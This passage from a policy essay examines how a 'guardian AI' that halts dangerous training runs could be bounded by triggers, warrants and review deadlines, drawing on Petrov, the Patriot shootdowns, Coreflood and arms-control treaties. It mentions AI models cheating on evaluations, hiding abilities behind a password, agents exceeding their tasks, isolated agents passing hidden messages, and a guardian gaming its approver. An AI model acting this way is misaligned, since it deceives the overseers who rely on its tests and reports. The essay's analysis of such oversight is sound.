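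The developer would have chosen the conditions and judged whether they had occurred. Outsiders could have criticised the conditions, since the developer would have published an edited version of its protocol and shown the full text to the state's attorney general on request. With a guardian AI, the enforcer would be separate from the target. This would remove the developer's temptation to overlook its own trigger, but it would also make it more important that people can contest the rule.

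According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, objected to the shutdown requirement, arguing that other developers would be reluctant to build on a model that somebody might switch off. The bill as passed did not require a developer to shut down copies outside its control, so a firm running its own downloaded copy had less to fear. A firm that rented access to the developer's model would still have depended on conditions it had not chosen and perhaps could not read in full. Such firms would have good reason to attend a hearing on a guardian's triggers.

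### Testing the policy as well as the rule

Because a guardian AI is software, reviewers can test how it applies a rule as well as read the rule's text. They can run it through ten thousand simulated emergencies and erase its memory after each one, which is impossible with a police officer. They can also change a single fact and see whether the decision changes. Laboratories could submit records of their own harmless runs to find out whether the guardian would have halted them, which is about as close as a future target can get to arguing its case in advance.

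The number of test cases needed is manageable. If a guardian's true error rate is r, it has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without an error. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 harmless test cases without a wrongful halt, testers could be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 training runs a year, that would mean at most about one wrongful halt a year on average. Every substantial change to the guardian would require a new set of tests.

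This reasoning assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Testers can draw harmless cases from actual training runs, but they have no records of AI catastrophes, so they would have to invent the dangerous cases. They can't include a danger that nobody has imagined. They can also learn little from a simulation about how real laboratories will behave once they know a guardian is watching them.

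The guardian may also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and Perez observes that an AI system could do something similar without any human planning it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a password. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. A guardian built by similar methods might do the same, although none of these models was a guardian.

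Testers could let the guardian watch real training runs for a year without any power to act, and compare its intended decisions with what happened. This would avoid much of the artificiality of simulated cases, but it wouldn't rule out the possibility that the guardian would behave well only until it received its powers.

### The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker outside Moscow. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was monitoring the Oko early-warning satellites. A satellite signal had triggered the alarm after computers interpreted it as a missile launch in the United States. The computers then reported four more launches.

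Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) recounts that the alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters. In less than five minutes he decided the alert was false, and he did not report an attack. According to a press account held by the National Security Archive, he could relax only about 23 minutes later, when any missiles would already have landed.

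Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons. He thought a real American attack would involve a barrage of missiles rather than five, and he did not fully trust the satellites. Ground radar was more reliable and would have picked up real missiles some minutes after launch, but it showed nothing unusual.

The people who wrote a trigger could have put some of this into the rule, for example by requiring confirmation by radar. They could also have told the system to ignore an attack by only five missiles, but an enemy who learned of that exception might have used it. Petrov only had to notice that this alarm looked wrong, not foresee every kind of false alarm.

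The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that people credit Petrov's decision with preventing a mistaken nuclear attack. Nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the warning, and another officer might have followed orders. But the Soviet system left room for his judgment because it sent the alert automatically but did not launch the missiles automatically. A guardian with permission to retaliate on the satellite signal alone would have started a nuclear war.

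### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the crew of a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait had much less time than Petrov. Their system identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including failure to answer a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. On March 22, a British Tornado jet descending towards its base followed a path like that of a missile that homes in on radar. It did not answer the query, probably because of a power failure that the airmen could not see.

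The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the crew had complied with their rules for self-defence. But the designers had based the system's classification criteria on radar-homing missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

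Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the result in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but their launchers would remain on standby until somebody ordered them to readiness. Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference made a false missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to readiness, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

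After the launch, people could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not done so, but Hawley thinks this was unfair and relied on hindsight. The standby arrangement was a sensible precaution, and automatic mode made sense against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for operators to direct every step, but combining the two created the danger. A guardian's reviewers would need to test all its rules together, and again whenever somebody added a safeguard.

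The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, found that the Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With some 60 batteries in the field, there may have been millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very low error rate could get someone killed.

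The board recommended giving operators more control, but that would help only if they had enough time and information to tell when the machine was wrong. Humans made the decision to fire on the Tornado, but they had one minute to make it, and the equipment that would have connected them directly to headquarters was still on its way from the United States.

### Broad, narrow and outdated triggers

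The Patriot's criteria were too broad, and regulators can make the same mistake with a whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Perez recounts that a court blocked the order, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A guardian that halted every large training run after one accident would be open to the same objection.

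Narrow triggers have the opposite problem, because they can miss unexpected threats. If the Patriot's designers had limited its triggers to missiles Iraq was known to have, the Tornado would probably have survived, but an unexpected Iraqi weapon might have got through. This is a serious problem for a guardian AI, because the AI system it most needs to stop may be unlike any earlier one.

A target that knows the threshold can also stay just below it. Under the California bill, a developer could have avoided the shutdown requirement by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Whether it met the bill's $100 million test would have depended on its own estimate of training costs. Keeping the thresholds secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent laboratories from contesting them. The bill's compromise was to publish an edited version and give the attorney general the full text. This could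 work for a guardian if a few independent experts saw the full text and argued against it on the laboratories' behalf.

An AI agent can cross a threshold without trying to. Perez describes agents that drift beyond their assigned task through small steps that each seem reasonable. In one study, a simple monitor detected most violations three or four steps before they occurred. A trigger that tracks the direction of an agent's behaviour may therefore catch what a fixed limit on each step would miss, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

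Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated. DeepSeek's two-month training run for V3 would have totalled about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the California threshold, even if each of its 2,048 chips had performed two thousand trillion operations per second without a break. As developers learn to get more from each operation, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The bill allowed for this by requiring a state agency to update the definition from 2027, but the old threshold stayed in force if the agency did nothing.

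### Expiry, second signals and reversible steps

An expiry date reverses that default. If people do not renew a trigger after, say, a year, the guardian loses the power that trigger gave it. The trigger's supporters then have to show regularly that its threshold still makes sense. However, laboratories could delay the renewal and leave the world unguarded. To prevent this, an expired trigger could still let the guardian raise alarms and impose short pauses, but not do permanent damage.

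Requiring two independent signals reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 training runs, a single detector raised about 50 false alarms a year. If the guardian acts only when a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and the two make unrelated mistakes, false alarms fall to between two and three a year. The chance of missing the dangerous run rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

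With the earlier losses of 100 for a wrongful strike and 10,000 for a catastrophe, requiring a second signal avoids about 4,700 in needless destruction and adds about 100 in expected loss from catastrophe. The requirement is worthwhile unless a catastrophe is more than roughly 4,800 times as bad as a wrongful strike. People who fear extinction would say it is far worse than that, so they might want the guardian to act on one signal.

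The benefit also depends on how independent the signals are. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 25 would remain. In 1983, satellites and ground radar observed different things by different means, so the radar could reveal the satellites' mistake. The Patriot crew effectively had two signals too, the flight path and the missing reply, but the second was weak. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. For a training run, two readings from the developer's own logs would be little better than one, because the same person or model could falsify both. An outside measurement of the chips' activity would be harder to manipulate.

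A second signal may take time to arrive, as it did from the Soviet radar. The guardian could therefore pause a training run after the first signal, then wait for the second signal and human approval before doing anything permanent. This would address much of the concern about extinction, because the guardian would still respond to every alarm immediately. If the alarm were false, the laboratory would lose a few hours or days.

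In the remaining cases a pause is impossible, for example because the guardian can reach the machines only with a missile. Anyone who wants to approve automatic destruction in these cases should have to say at the hearing how many wrongful strikes they would accept for each real danger stopped. For comparison, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while engaging nine enemy missiles.

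## Approval of each act: the warrant model

Unlike rules fixed in advance, a warrant requires someone to consider the facts of the particular case. The police describe one search or seizure to a judge and may go ahead only if the judge approves it. A guardian AI that raised an alarm would likewise have to apply for permission to act, and someone outside the system would decide whether the facts justified the proposed act.

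No court has this job today. Perez points out that US law does not settle who may order an AI system stopped. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how little an enforcer may have to explain. The government never published the order, stated its legal basis, or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. A judge would have wanted to hear those points before the models went offline.

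### The parts of a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a warrant only if there is "probable cause", a sworn statement supports it, and it describes exactly where the police will search and what they will seize. The approver must also be independent. Justice Robert Jackson explained in 1948 that officers compete to catch criminals, so someone with no stake in catching them should decide what the officers' evidence proves. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of search warrants in Utah, quotes this passage at the start.

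Officers have a reason to tell the truth under oath because they can go to prison for lying. Since nobody can imprison a guardian AI, a named person at the organisation running it would have to swear that the records attached to each application were complete. The sensors would also have to store their readings where neither the guardian nor its operators could alter them.

Probable cause is a modest standard. In the nineteenth century the Supreme Court defined it as facts that would lead a prudent and cautious person to believe that someone had committed the offence, and the court has since declined to reduce it to precise rules. The standard suits a search because a search is a way to find out whether the suspicion is correct, which bombing a laboratory is not. A guardian might therefore need only probable cause to read a laboratory's logs, but stronger evidence to lock its chips and much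 stronger evidence to destroy anything.

A warrant's exact description of its target keeps an enforcer from exceeding its permission, for instance by using a warrant for one hall of a data centre to shut down the whole building. Warrants also expire, and officers file a return, a list of what they took, which a judge can compare with what the warrant allowed.

### An application to disable one cluster

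Police warrant applications in Utah usually have five parts. The officer identifies himself and the suspected crime, describes the property, summarises his own experience, sets out the facts, and states what he wants permission to do. Lawyers call the summary of experience the "hero statement". A guardian AI's equivalent of this statement would be its record of earlier alarms, including the false ones.

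The following application is invented. It concerns a cluster, a group of connected chips working on one training run.

| Part | What the guardian would submit |
|---|---|
| Applicant | The guardian, under its mandate to stop models that can escape. The duty engineer swears that the attached records are complete. |
| Target | Cluster 7 in hall B of a named data centre: 2,048 chips, all rented by one laboratory |
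| Act | Cut the cluster's outside connections, save the run, lock the chips. Damage no hardware and delete no data. |
| Facts | At 14:00 the latest saved version of the model copied itself to another machine in 3 of 100 trials. A fresh copy did so in 4 of 100. |
| Level of suspicion | 30 percent. Earlier alarms at this level were correct in 11 of 40 cases. |
| Facts against | Traffic leaving the cluster has doubled, but the laboratory often makes backups at this hour. |
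| Deadline | The model may be able to leave by 20:00 and the lock takes an hour, so the guardian must begin by 19:00. |
| Effects on others | A hospital on the same network loses its connection for about five minutes. |
| Reason for secrecy | The laboratory could send a copy of the model elsewhere in nine minutes. |
| Expiry | The permission lapses at 19:00 if unused. The chips unlock after 72 hours unless a reviewer extends the lock. |
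| Report back | Within 24 hours, a full account to the reviewer and the laboratory, with any errors |

The row of facts against the application may be the most useful to a reviewer, but an applicant has the least reason to fill it in honestly. If the guardian did not mention the backups, the doubled traffic would look like the start of an escape. A reviewer should therefore receive the raw sensor records as well as the guardian's account.

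### Deciding without the target

A judge who considers a search warrant normally hears only from the police, in what lawyers call a one-sided or ex parte application. Outside criminal investigations, US courts treat such applications as exceptional. In *Doe v. SexSearch.com* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio set out the usual test for granting a temporary order without notice. The applicant must show that it will otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable injury, and must give a good reason for not telling the opponent.

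A guardian would often have a good reason to keep its application secret from the laboratory. A laboratory that learned of the application could copy the model's parameters (weights) or load its most valuable hardware onto a truck. It could also program its machines to send out a copy at the first sign of an investigation.

But secrecy also excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down the door of Breonna Taylor's home and shot her dead, although she was not a suspect in their investigation. A judge had approved the raid, and Taylor could not dispute the warrant application because she did not know it existed. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations found that the officers who applied for the warrant had committed perjury, and the judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

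The two risks can be compared using the earlier example, in which the danger was real with a probability of 10 percent, a catastrophe counted as a loss of 10,000 and wrongful destruction as a loss of 100. If a warning lets a dangerous target escape with probability w, it adds 1,000w to the expected loss. If the reviewer would otherwise approve action against one harmless target in ten, a warning reduces the expected loss by at most 9, and only if every innocent laboratory clears itself. Warning the target is then worthwhile only if w is below 0.9 percent. If the reviewer would approve action against 98 percent of harmless targets, the limit rises to almost 9 percent, because the laboratory's reply is then almost its only protection.

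Whether a warning helps depends on who receives it. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and would presumably have stopped them if somebody had told it what they were doing. A guardian that suspected an accident could telephone the laboratory's director rather than send an email the model might read. But calling would be a mistake if the director were building a weapon.

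Some courts appoint an advocate to argue the absent party's side. Since 2015, the US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has had to appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In Britain, special advocates with security clearance represent people whom a court excludes from secret parts of their own case. After seeing the secret evidence, an advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without the court's permission.

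An advocate for the laboratory could ask the guardian what else might explain its readings and have it recalculate its suspicion assuming the extra traffic was a backup. She could also argue that cutting the connections would be enough, without locking the chips. But she could not say whether a backup was running that afternoon, because only the laboratory's staff would know.

Laboratories could reduce this problem by giving the advocate a sealed file in advance, with their backup schedules, planned tests and network maps. The advocate could check the guardian's claims against the file without alerting anyone. A dishonest laboratory might describe a planned escape as a backup, so the file could raise doubts about an alarm but shouldn't be enough to dismiss it.

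### A hearing in place of a warrant

If there is time to hear the target's side before acting, a warrant may add little. Judges disagreed about this in a case over two vacant, dilapidated apartment buildings in Dallas. Rosalyn Brown bought them and planned to have her brother, Charles Freeman, make the repairs, which city inspectors estimated would cost nearly $200,000. A board of private citizens held hearings in February and May 1994, both attended by Freeman, and voted for demolition. He and his sister could have appealed to a state court within twenty days but did not. The city tore the buildings down in December.

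They then sued in a federal court, which held that the city had needed a warrant, and a jury awarded them $20,000. On appeal, in *Freeman v. City of Dallas* (1999), two of three Fifth Circuit judges agreed with them. The two judges held that officials must get a warrant before permanently destroying someone's buildings unless there is an emergency. They also noted that officials who lawfully seize property can still act unlawfully by making a temporary loss permanent. For a guardian, this would mean that permission to lock chips does not include permission to burn them out.

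In *Freeman v. City of Dallas* (2001), the full Fifth Circuit reversed the panel's decision. The majority reasoned that the owners had already received notice, two hearings and a right of appeal. The kind of warrant they wanted would have protected them less than the appeal they had not used, because the city could have obtained it without telling them, merely by showing an official the board's own record. Judge James Dennis, who had written the panel's opinion on warrants, dissented. He found it strange that the city needed a warrant to inspect a building against the owner's wishes but not to demolish it.

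The majority's argument is persuasive where the target has had a real hearing. The earlier panel had explained that such a hearing matters because the person affected cannot test the accuracy of evidence that officials conceal. The panel concluded that the Dallas board had told Freeman enough, and the full court kept that part of the decision.

But Dallas took about ten months from the first hearing to the demolition, and a guardian with five hours could not offer a similar process. Even with that much time, the city sent the notice for one building to a previous owner, and Freeman learned that the board was considering that building only when he came to discuss the other. The full court ruled more than six years after the demolition, when the only remaining dispute was over money.

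### Three minutes in Utah

A judge can approve a warrant much faster than a board can hold a hearing. *On Warrants & Waiting* (Pearl, 2023) describes how American police now submit many warrant applications electronically, and judges can approve them on a phone or tablet, often without speaking to the officer. Utah's system records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides on it.

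De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these records for 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges and magistrates from March 2017 to January 2020. Of the applications that officers did not withdraw, judges approved 93 percent at the first attempt and 98 percent eventually. The median review took about three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

Warrant review was already hasty before it became electronic. In a study published in 1985, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings, which lasted a median of two minutes and twelve seconds. Electronic systems mainly save officers the journey to the judge. A guardian could save that time too, but the judge would still need time to think.

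The approved applications had a median length of 979 words, and judges spent a median of two minutes and fifty seconds on them. That is just enough time to read a typical application at 350 words per minute, but the time a judge spent on an application had almost no correlation with its length. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. A judge who skipped the standard language and read only the facts, a median of 465 words, would have had enough time in a typical case. But the length of the facts was just as weakly correlated with review time.

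A less worrying explanation for the high approval rate is that officers learn what judges require and may submit only strong cases. Judges also refused some applications, so approval was not automatic. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that officers' selection of cases may explain much of the result, but they think judges also missed weak applications. In a random sample of 231 approved warrants, they found some that were too vague or relied on uncorroborated evidence. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reported that members of Utah's judiciary disputed the findings.

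The approval rate alone cannot settle the dispute. A judge would approve 98 of 100 applications if two were flawed and the judge caught both, or if twenty were flawed and the judge caught only two. Nobody knows how many of the Utah applications were flawed, because the researchers had no way to grade all of them.

For a guardian AI, a 98 percent approval rate would be much harder to defend. In the earlier example of 1,000 training runs, the guardian raised about 51 alarms a year, about 50 of them false. A reviewer who approved 98 percent of them would let it act against at least 49 harmless laboratories. Even if the guardian waited for a second independent signal before requesting approval, it would still raise two or three false alarms for each correct one, so a good reviewer would refuse more than two-thirds of its requests.

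The guardian's supervisors could measure a reviewer's care directly by mixing applications with known flaws in with the real ones. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. If a reviewer approved nine out of ten flawed applications, the supervisors would know that the safeguard was failing before the guardian wrongly acted against a laboratory.

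The same example can show how much acting quickly matters. Suppose a real danger has a 1 percent chance per hour of getting beyond control, the guardian cannot hold the target while it waits for approval, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 1 percent of justified acts.

| Review | Harmless targets approved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 90 |
| 3 minutes | 98% | 99 |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 55 |
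| 3 minutes | 10% | 19 |
| 2 hours | 10% | 39 |

A three-minute review by someone who approves nearly everything is worse than no review, because the reviewer occasionally refuses to approve an action that would stop a real danger. Extending the review to two hours adds about 19 to the expected loss from catastrophe. The extension is worthwhile if the share of harmless targets that the reviewer approves action against falls from above about 31 percent to 10 percent.

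Refusals also took longer in Utah, with a median of almost seven minutes. The records do not show why, but judges may have needed the extra time to find a flaw or explain it. If so, a guardian that allowed its reviewers four minutes would give them enough time to agree but often not enough to object.

Approval rates also differed between judges within a single district, with some approving nearly every application and others fewer than 80 percent. Several police officers told the researchers that they often waited to apply until a more favourable judge was on duty. A guardian that could predict its reviewers' decisions would be better than any officer at choosing a favourable one, so someone else would have to assign the reviewer, preferably at random.

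### Approval after an emergency has begun

When even a few minutes are too long, some laws let officials begin first and apply for approval afterwards. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance without a court order, but must inform a judge at the time and submit a full application within seven days. In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue certain urgent surveillance warrants without a judge's prior approval. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then decide by the end of the third working day after the warrant's issue whether to approve it.

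These deadlines would be slow for an AI emergency. The Hugging Face intrusion reached the company's production machines on a Saturday and was over by Monday. For a warrant issued that Saturday, the British deadline would have been Wednesday and the American deadline the following Saturday.

Late approval is still useful for surveillance because a judge who refuses approval can end the surveillance. In Britain, the agency must then stop as soon as it can, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it collected. In the United States, the government generally cannot use the information as evidence after a refusal, but may still use it with the attorney general's approval if someone's life or safety is at risk. The remedy is incomplete because officials cannot forget a conversation they have heard. But the risk of losing what they collected discourages them from declaring needless emergencies.

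If a guardian destroys a laboratory on Saturday and a judge refuses approval on Wednesday, the refusal comes too late to prevent the destruction. The guardian also loses nothing by the refusal, because it has already achieved its purpose.

Locking chips is more like surveillance, since a judge can order the guardian to unlock them. The guardian could have a few hours to apply to the judge, and the chips would unlock automatically if it missed the deadline. That would give the guardian a reason to send its evidence promptly. The deadline does not settle what should happen if the guardian applies in time but the judge does not answer.

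### The Coreflood order of 2011

American courts have already approved remotely disabling software on other people's computers. Criminals used a malicious program called Coreflood to steal passwords from hundreds of thousands of infected machines, each of which regularly contacted a server for instructions. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), a filing in a later case, the government sued Coreflood's operators on April 11, 2011. The court issued its order the next day.

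The Department of Justice's next report to the court, *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), describes how officials carried out the order. They seized five of the criminals' servers under search warrants and set up two substitutes. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute, the substitute sent back a command to stop Coreflood. The program started again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the substitute had to keep repeating the command. If the judge had withdrawn permission, Coreflood would have started running again at each computer's next restart.

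The operation had several features that a guardian's warrant should have. The officials sent the stop command only to computers in the United States. They did not collect the contents of the infected machines, so they could not count the machines exactly. They planned to remove Coreflood permanently only where a victim had agreed in writing. Eleven days after the order, they told the judge what they had done and asked to continue for another 30 days. The Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* records that the court agreed.

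By then, daily contacts from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent, which the government credited to the order. Contacts from abroad had also fallen, by more than 75 percent, although foreign computers received no stop command. Seizing the servers had prevented Coreflood from updating itself, which let antivirus companies catch up with it everywhere, so much of the fall may have come from the seizures rather than the commands. American victims had also received more warnings than foreign ones, which makes the effect of the commands harder to isolate.

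The judge heard only the government's side, and the government knew the thirteen defendants only as John Does. It emailed the court papers to their last known addresses the day after the order, and none of them appeared. The government then argued that its sworn statements were enough because nobody had disputed them. This was reasonable against anonymous thieves, who had no lawful use of Coreflood to defend, but a laboratory would have a lawful business and much more to say in its defense.

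The owners of the infected computers did not take part either, although officials were sending commands to their machines. These owners included three airports, a police department and about twenty hospitals and health companies. A faulty command could have harmed people with no connection to the crime. The government instead reported a benefit to a hospital network, which could investigate and repair its roughly 2,000 infected computers without also having to stop a continuing loss of data.

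Later operations followed the same pattern. In another case that the government filed secretly, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania issued a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, which instructed the defendants to argue why the court should not extend the temporary order. A guardian's warrant could do the same, with the hearing starting as soon as secrecy was no longer useful. For the cluster in the invented application, that would be as soon as the guardian had cut the outside connections.

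### An approver that answers in seconds

If the review window is only a minute or two, a second AI system might be the only possible reviewer. It would at least read every application. De Figueiredo and colleagues trained a language model to pick out the factual passages in about 25,000 affidavits, and it was more than 98 percent accurate on a blind test of 1,000 warrants. Deciding whether the facts justify a search is harder, and deciding whether they justify disabling a laboratory is harder still.

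The main danger is that the approver makes the same mistakes as the guardian. If both learned from similar data that unusual traffic means an escape, the approver will confirm a false alarm in seconds, and people will wrongly treat the agreement as evidence of an escape. Buying the approver from a competing company may not prevent this if both companies trained their models on much of the same material.

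Let s be the share of the guardian's false alarms that also fool the approver because of a common flaw, and let a be the chance that each of the others fools it. The approver then wrongly approves a share of

s + (1 − s)a.

Suppose s is 50 percent and a is 10 percent. Out of 50 false alarms, the approver lets through 27 or 28. If its developers reduce a to 1 percent, it still lets through 25. If they instead keep a at 10 percent and reduce s to 10 percent, it lets through nine or ten. The developers should therefore put most of their effort into making the approver different from the guardian.

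A different company could build the reviewing system, using different methods and data. The reviewing system could take its own measurements of the cluster and assess them before it saw the guardian's conclusion. The two systems should be able to communicate only through the warrant application, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to leave each other messages.

Developers could also train the approver to look for reasons to refuse. It would then catch more false alarms but probably block more justified acts. In the example, wrongly refusing 1 percent of justified acts adds 10 to the expected loss, and refusing 5 percent adds 50. If the catastrophe were larger, a suspicious approver could easily do more harm than good.

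A guardian might also learn how to get its applications approved. Officers in Utah could revise and resubmit a refused application, and they submitted one application seventeen times. If a guardian had a copy of the approver's software, it could test thousands of versions in private and submit one that passed. Its operators would have to deny it access to that software, limit resubmissions and send every refused draft to a human auditor.

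Even with these precautions, people should be reluctant to let one machine authorise another to destroy a laboratory. The automated approver is better suited to acts that a person can undo a few hours later. For the cluster in the application, the approver could let the guardian begin locking the chips at 14:01, and a judge could spend the evening deciding whether to unlock them.

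## Votes, deadlines and what happens when reviewers do not answer

Suppose a guardian AI has locked a laboratory's chips and asked a judge for permission to keep them locked, but the judge has not replied by the next morning. The chips stay locked if silence counts as permission under the rule and start up again if it counts as refusal, so whoever wrote the rule has in effect decided the case.

A body that reviews a guardian's requests needs a voting threshold, a deadline and a default answer that takes effect if it misses the deadline. The default determines who gains from delay. If silence means approval, the guardian gains, and it could slow the reviewers down by sending them thousands of pages of sensor records in the middle of the night. If silence means refusal, the target gains, so a laboratory could bury the reviewers in objections, and a dangerous AI could try to cut off their telephones.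 Having no deadline amounts to refusal for as long as the reviewers stay silent, and a guardian that must wait indefinitely will sooner or later act too late.

The drafters of two arms-control treaties and an American banking law each handled this differently.

| | Chemical weapons inspection | Nuclear test inspection | Seizure of a failing financial company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council of 41 states | Council of 51 states | One federal court |
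| Votes | Three quarters of all members to stop it | 30 to approve it | The court's ruling |
| Deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| If the votes or the ruling do not come | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection | Seizure goes ahead |
| Target's part | No vote | May speak but not vote | May object at a closed hearing |
| Used by 2025 | Never | Never, as the treaty is not in force | Never |

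### Two ways to approve an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another. The requesting state sends its request to the treaty's Executive Council and its Director-General at the same time. If the request is in order, the Director-General starts preparing at once and gives the state to be inspected at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the border.

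The Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Its discussions may not delay the inspectors. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members vote against stopping it, abstain or do not respond.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 puts the burden on the state that requests an inspection. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 who oppose the inspection or stay silent can prevent it. The longer deadline gives the target time to reply. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the inspections, the Director-General must pass the request to the target within six hours. The target then has 72 hours to explain the event, perhaps by showing that foreign seismometers had picked up a mining blast, and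 the Council receives this explanation before it votes.

Suppose that on each council 40 percent of the members want an inspection, 40 percent oppose it and 20 percent are undecided. The chemical inspection would go ahead, but the nuclear inspection would not. Even if all the undecided members joined the opponents, the chemical inspection would still go ahead.

The nuclear treaty's default changes once the inspectors have arrived. They must send a progress report within 25 days, and they may then carry on unless a majority of the Council votes within 72 hours to stop them. To drill, they need a majority in favour. If they later recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the Council vote against that. These rules make it harder to begin an intrusive step than to continue a mild one, and very hard to keep inspectors in a country once they want to leave.

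A guardian's rules could borrow this pattern for any action that continues over time. Approval by default is tolerable for an inspection because a mistaken one causes the target some disruption and perhaps exposes some secrets, and the Council can limit that harm by voting on the twenty-sixth day to send the inspectors home. A vote that late could not help a laboratory that the guardian had destroyed on the first day.

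Both treaties also discourage frivolous requests. The chemical weapons council reviews each inspection afterwards and can consider making the accuser pay for it if the request was abusive, while the nuclear council could suspend the accuser's right to request more inspections. A guardian cannot pay, but it could lose the right to proceed when reviewers do not answer. After a certain number of false alarms, for example, it might need positive votes even to inspect.

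It is hard to know how well any of this would work under pressure. According to the research institute SIPRI, the chemical weapons treaty had 193 member states in December 2025, and there were serious compliance concerns, mainly about Syria and Russia. Yet no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection by then. The OPCW (2025), which carries out the treaty, was still reporting on its readiness to conduct one, as successive conferences of members had asked.

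States may have feared a retaliatory request, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A guardian AI would probably have neither fear. In the earlier example of 1,000 training runs, it raised about 51 alarms a year, so it would make a request nearly every week.

### Twenty-four hours to rule on a liquidation

The banking law is closer to a guardian's harder cases, because a company that the government has liquidated usually can't be restored. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, lets the government seize a large financial company whose collapse might cause others to fail. The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

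For most companies, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, must first recommend the seizure. The Treasury Secretary then decides whether the company meets the legal conditions. If the company's own board consents, the FDIC takes over without going to court. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a secret petition in the federal district court in Washington, and the company may oppose it at a closed hearing.

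The court has 24 hours to rule after receiving the petition. If it does not rule in time, the government wins automatically and the FDIC can start liquidating. If the court rejects the petition, it must give reasons, and the Secretary may correct the petition and file it again at once. The company can appeal within 30 days, but no court may suspend the seizure during the appeal. If the company wins, the FDIC may already have sold most of the business.

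Congress wanted a quick decision because depositors and lenders withdraw their money once they suspect that a company is about to fail, which makes the failure certain. A court that took a week might have nothing left to protect. For the same reason, anyone who recklessly reveals the petition can go to prison for up to five years.

The legal scholar Thomas Merrill (2013) told a congressional committee that the act in effect makes the courts "rubber stamp" the government's decision. He objected partly to the deadline and partly to the narrow scope of review. The Secretary must make seven determinations, but the court may examine only two of them, namely whether the company is a financial company and whether it is failing or close to it. The court may not consider, for instance, whether a private buyer could have rescued the company. Even on the two determinations it may examine, the court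 must accept the Secretary's answer unless it is arbitrary and capricious.

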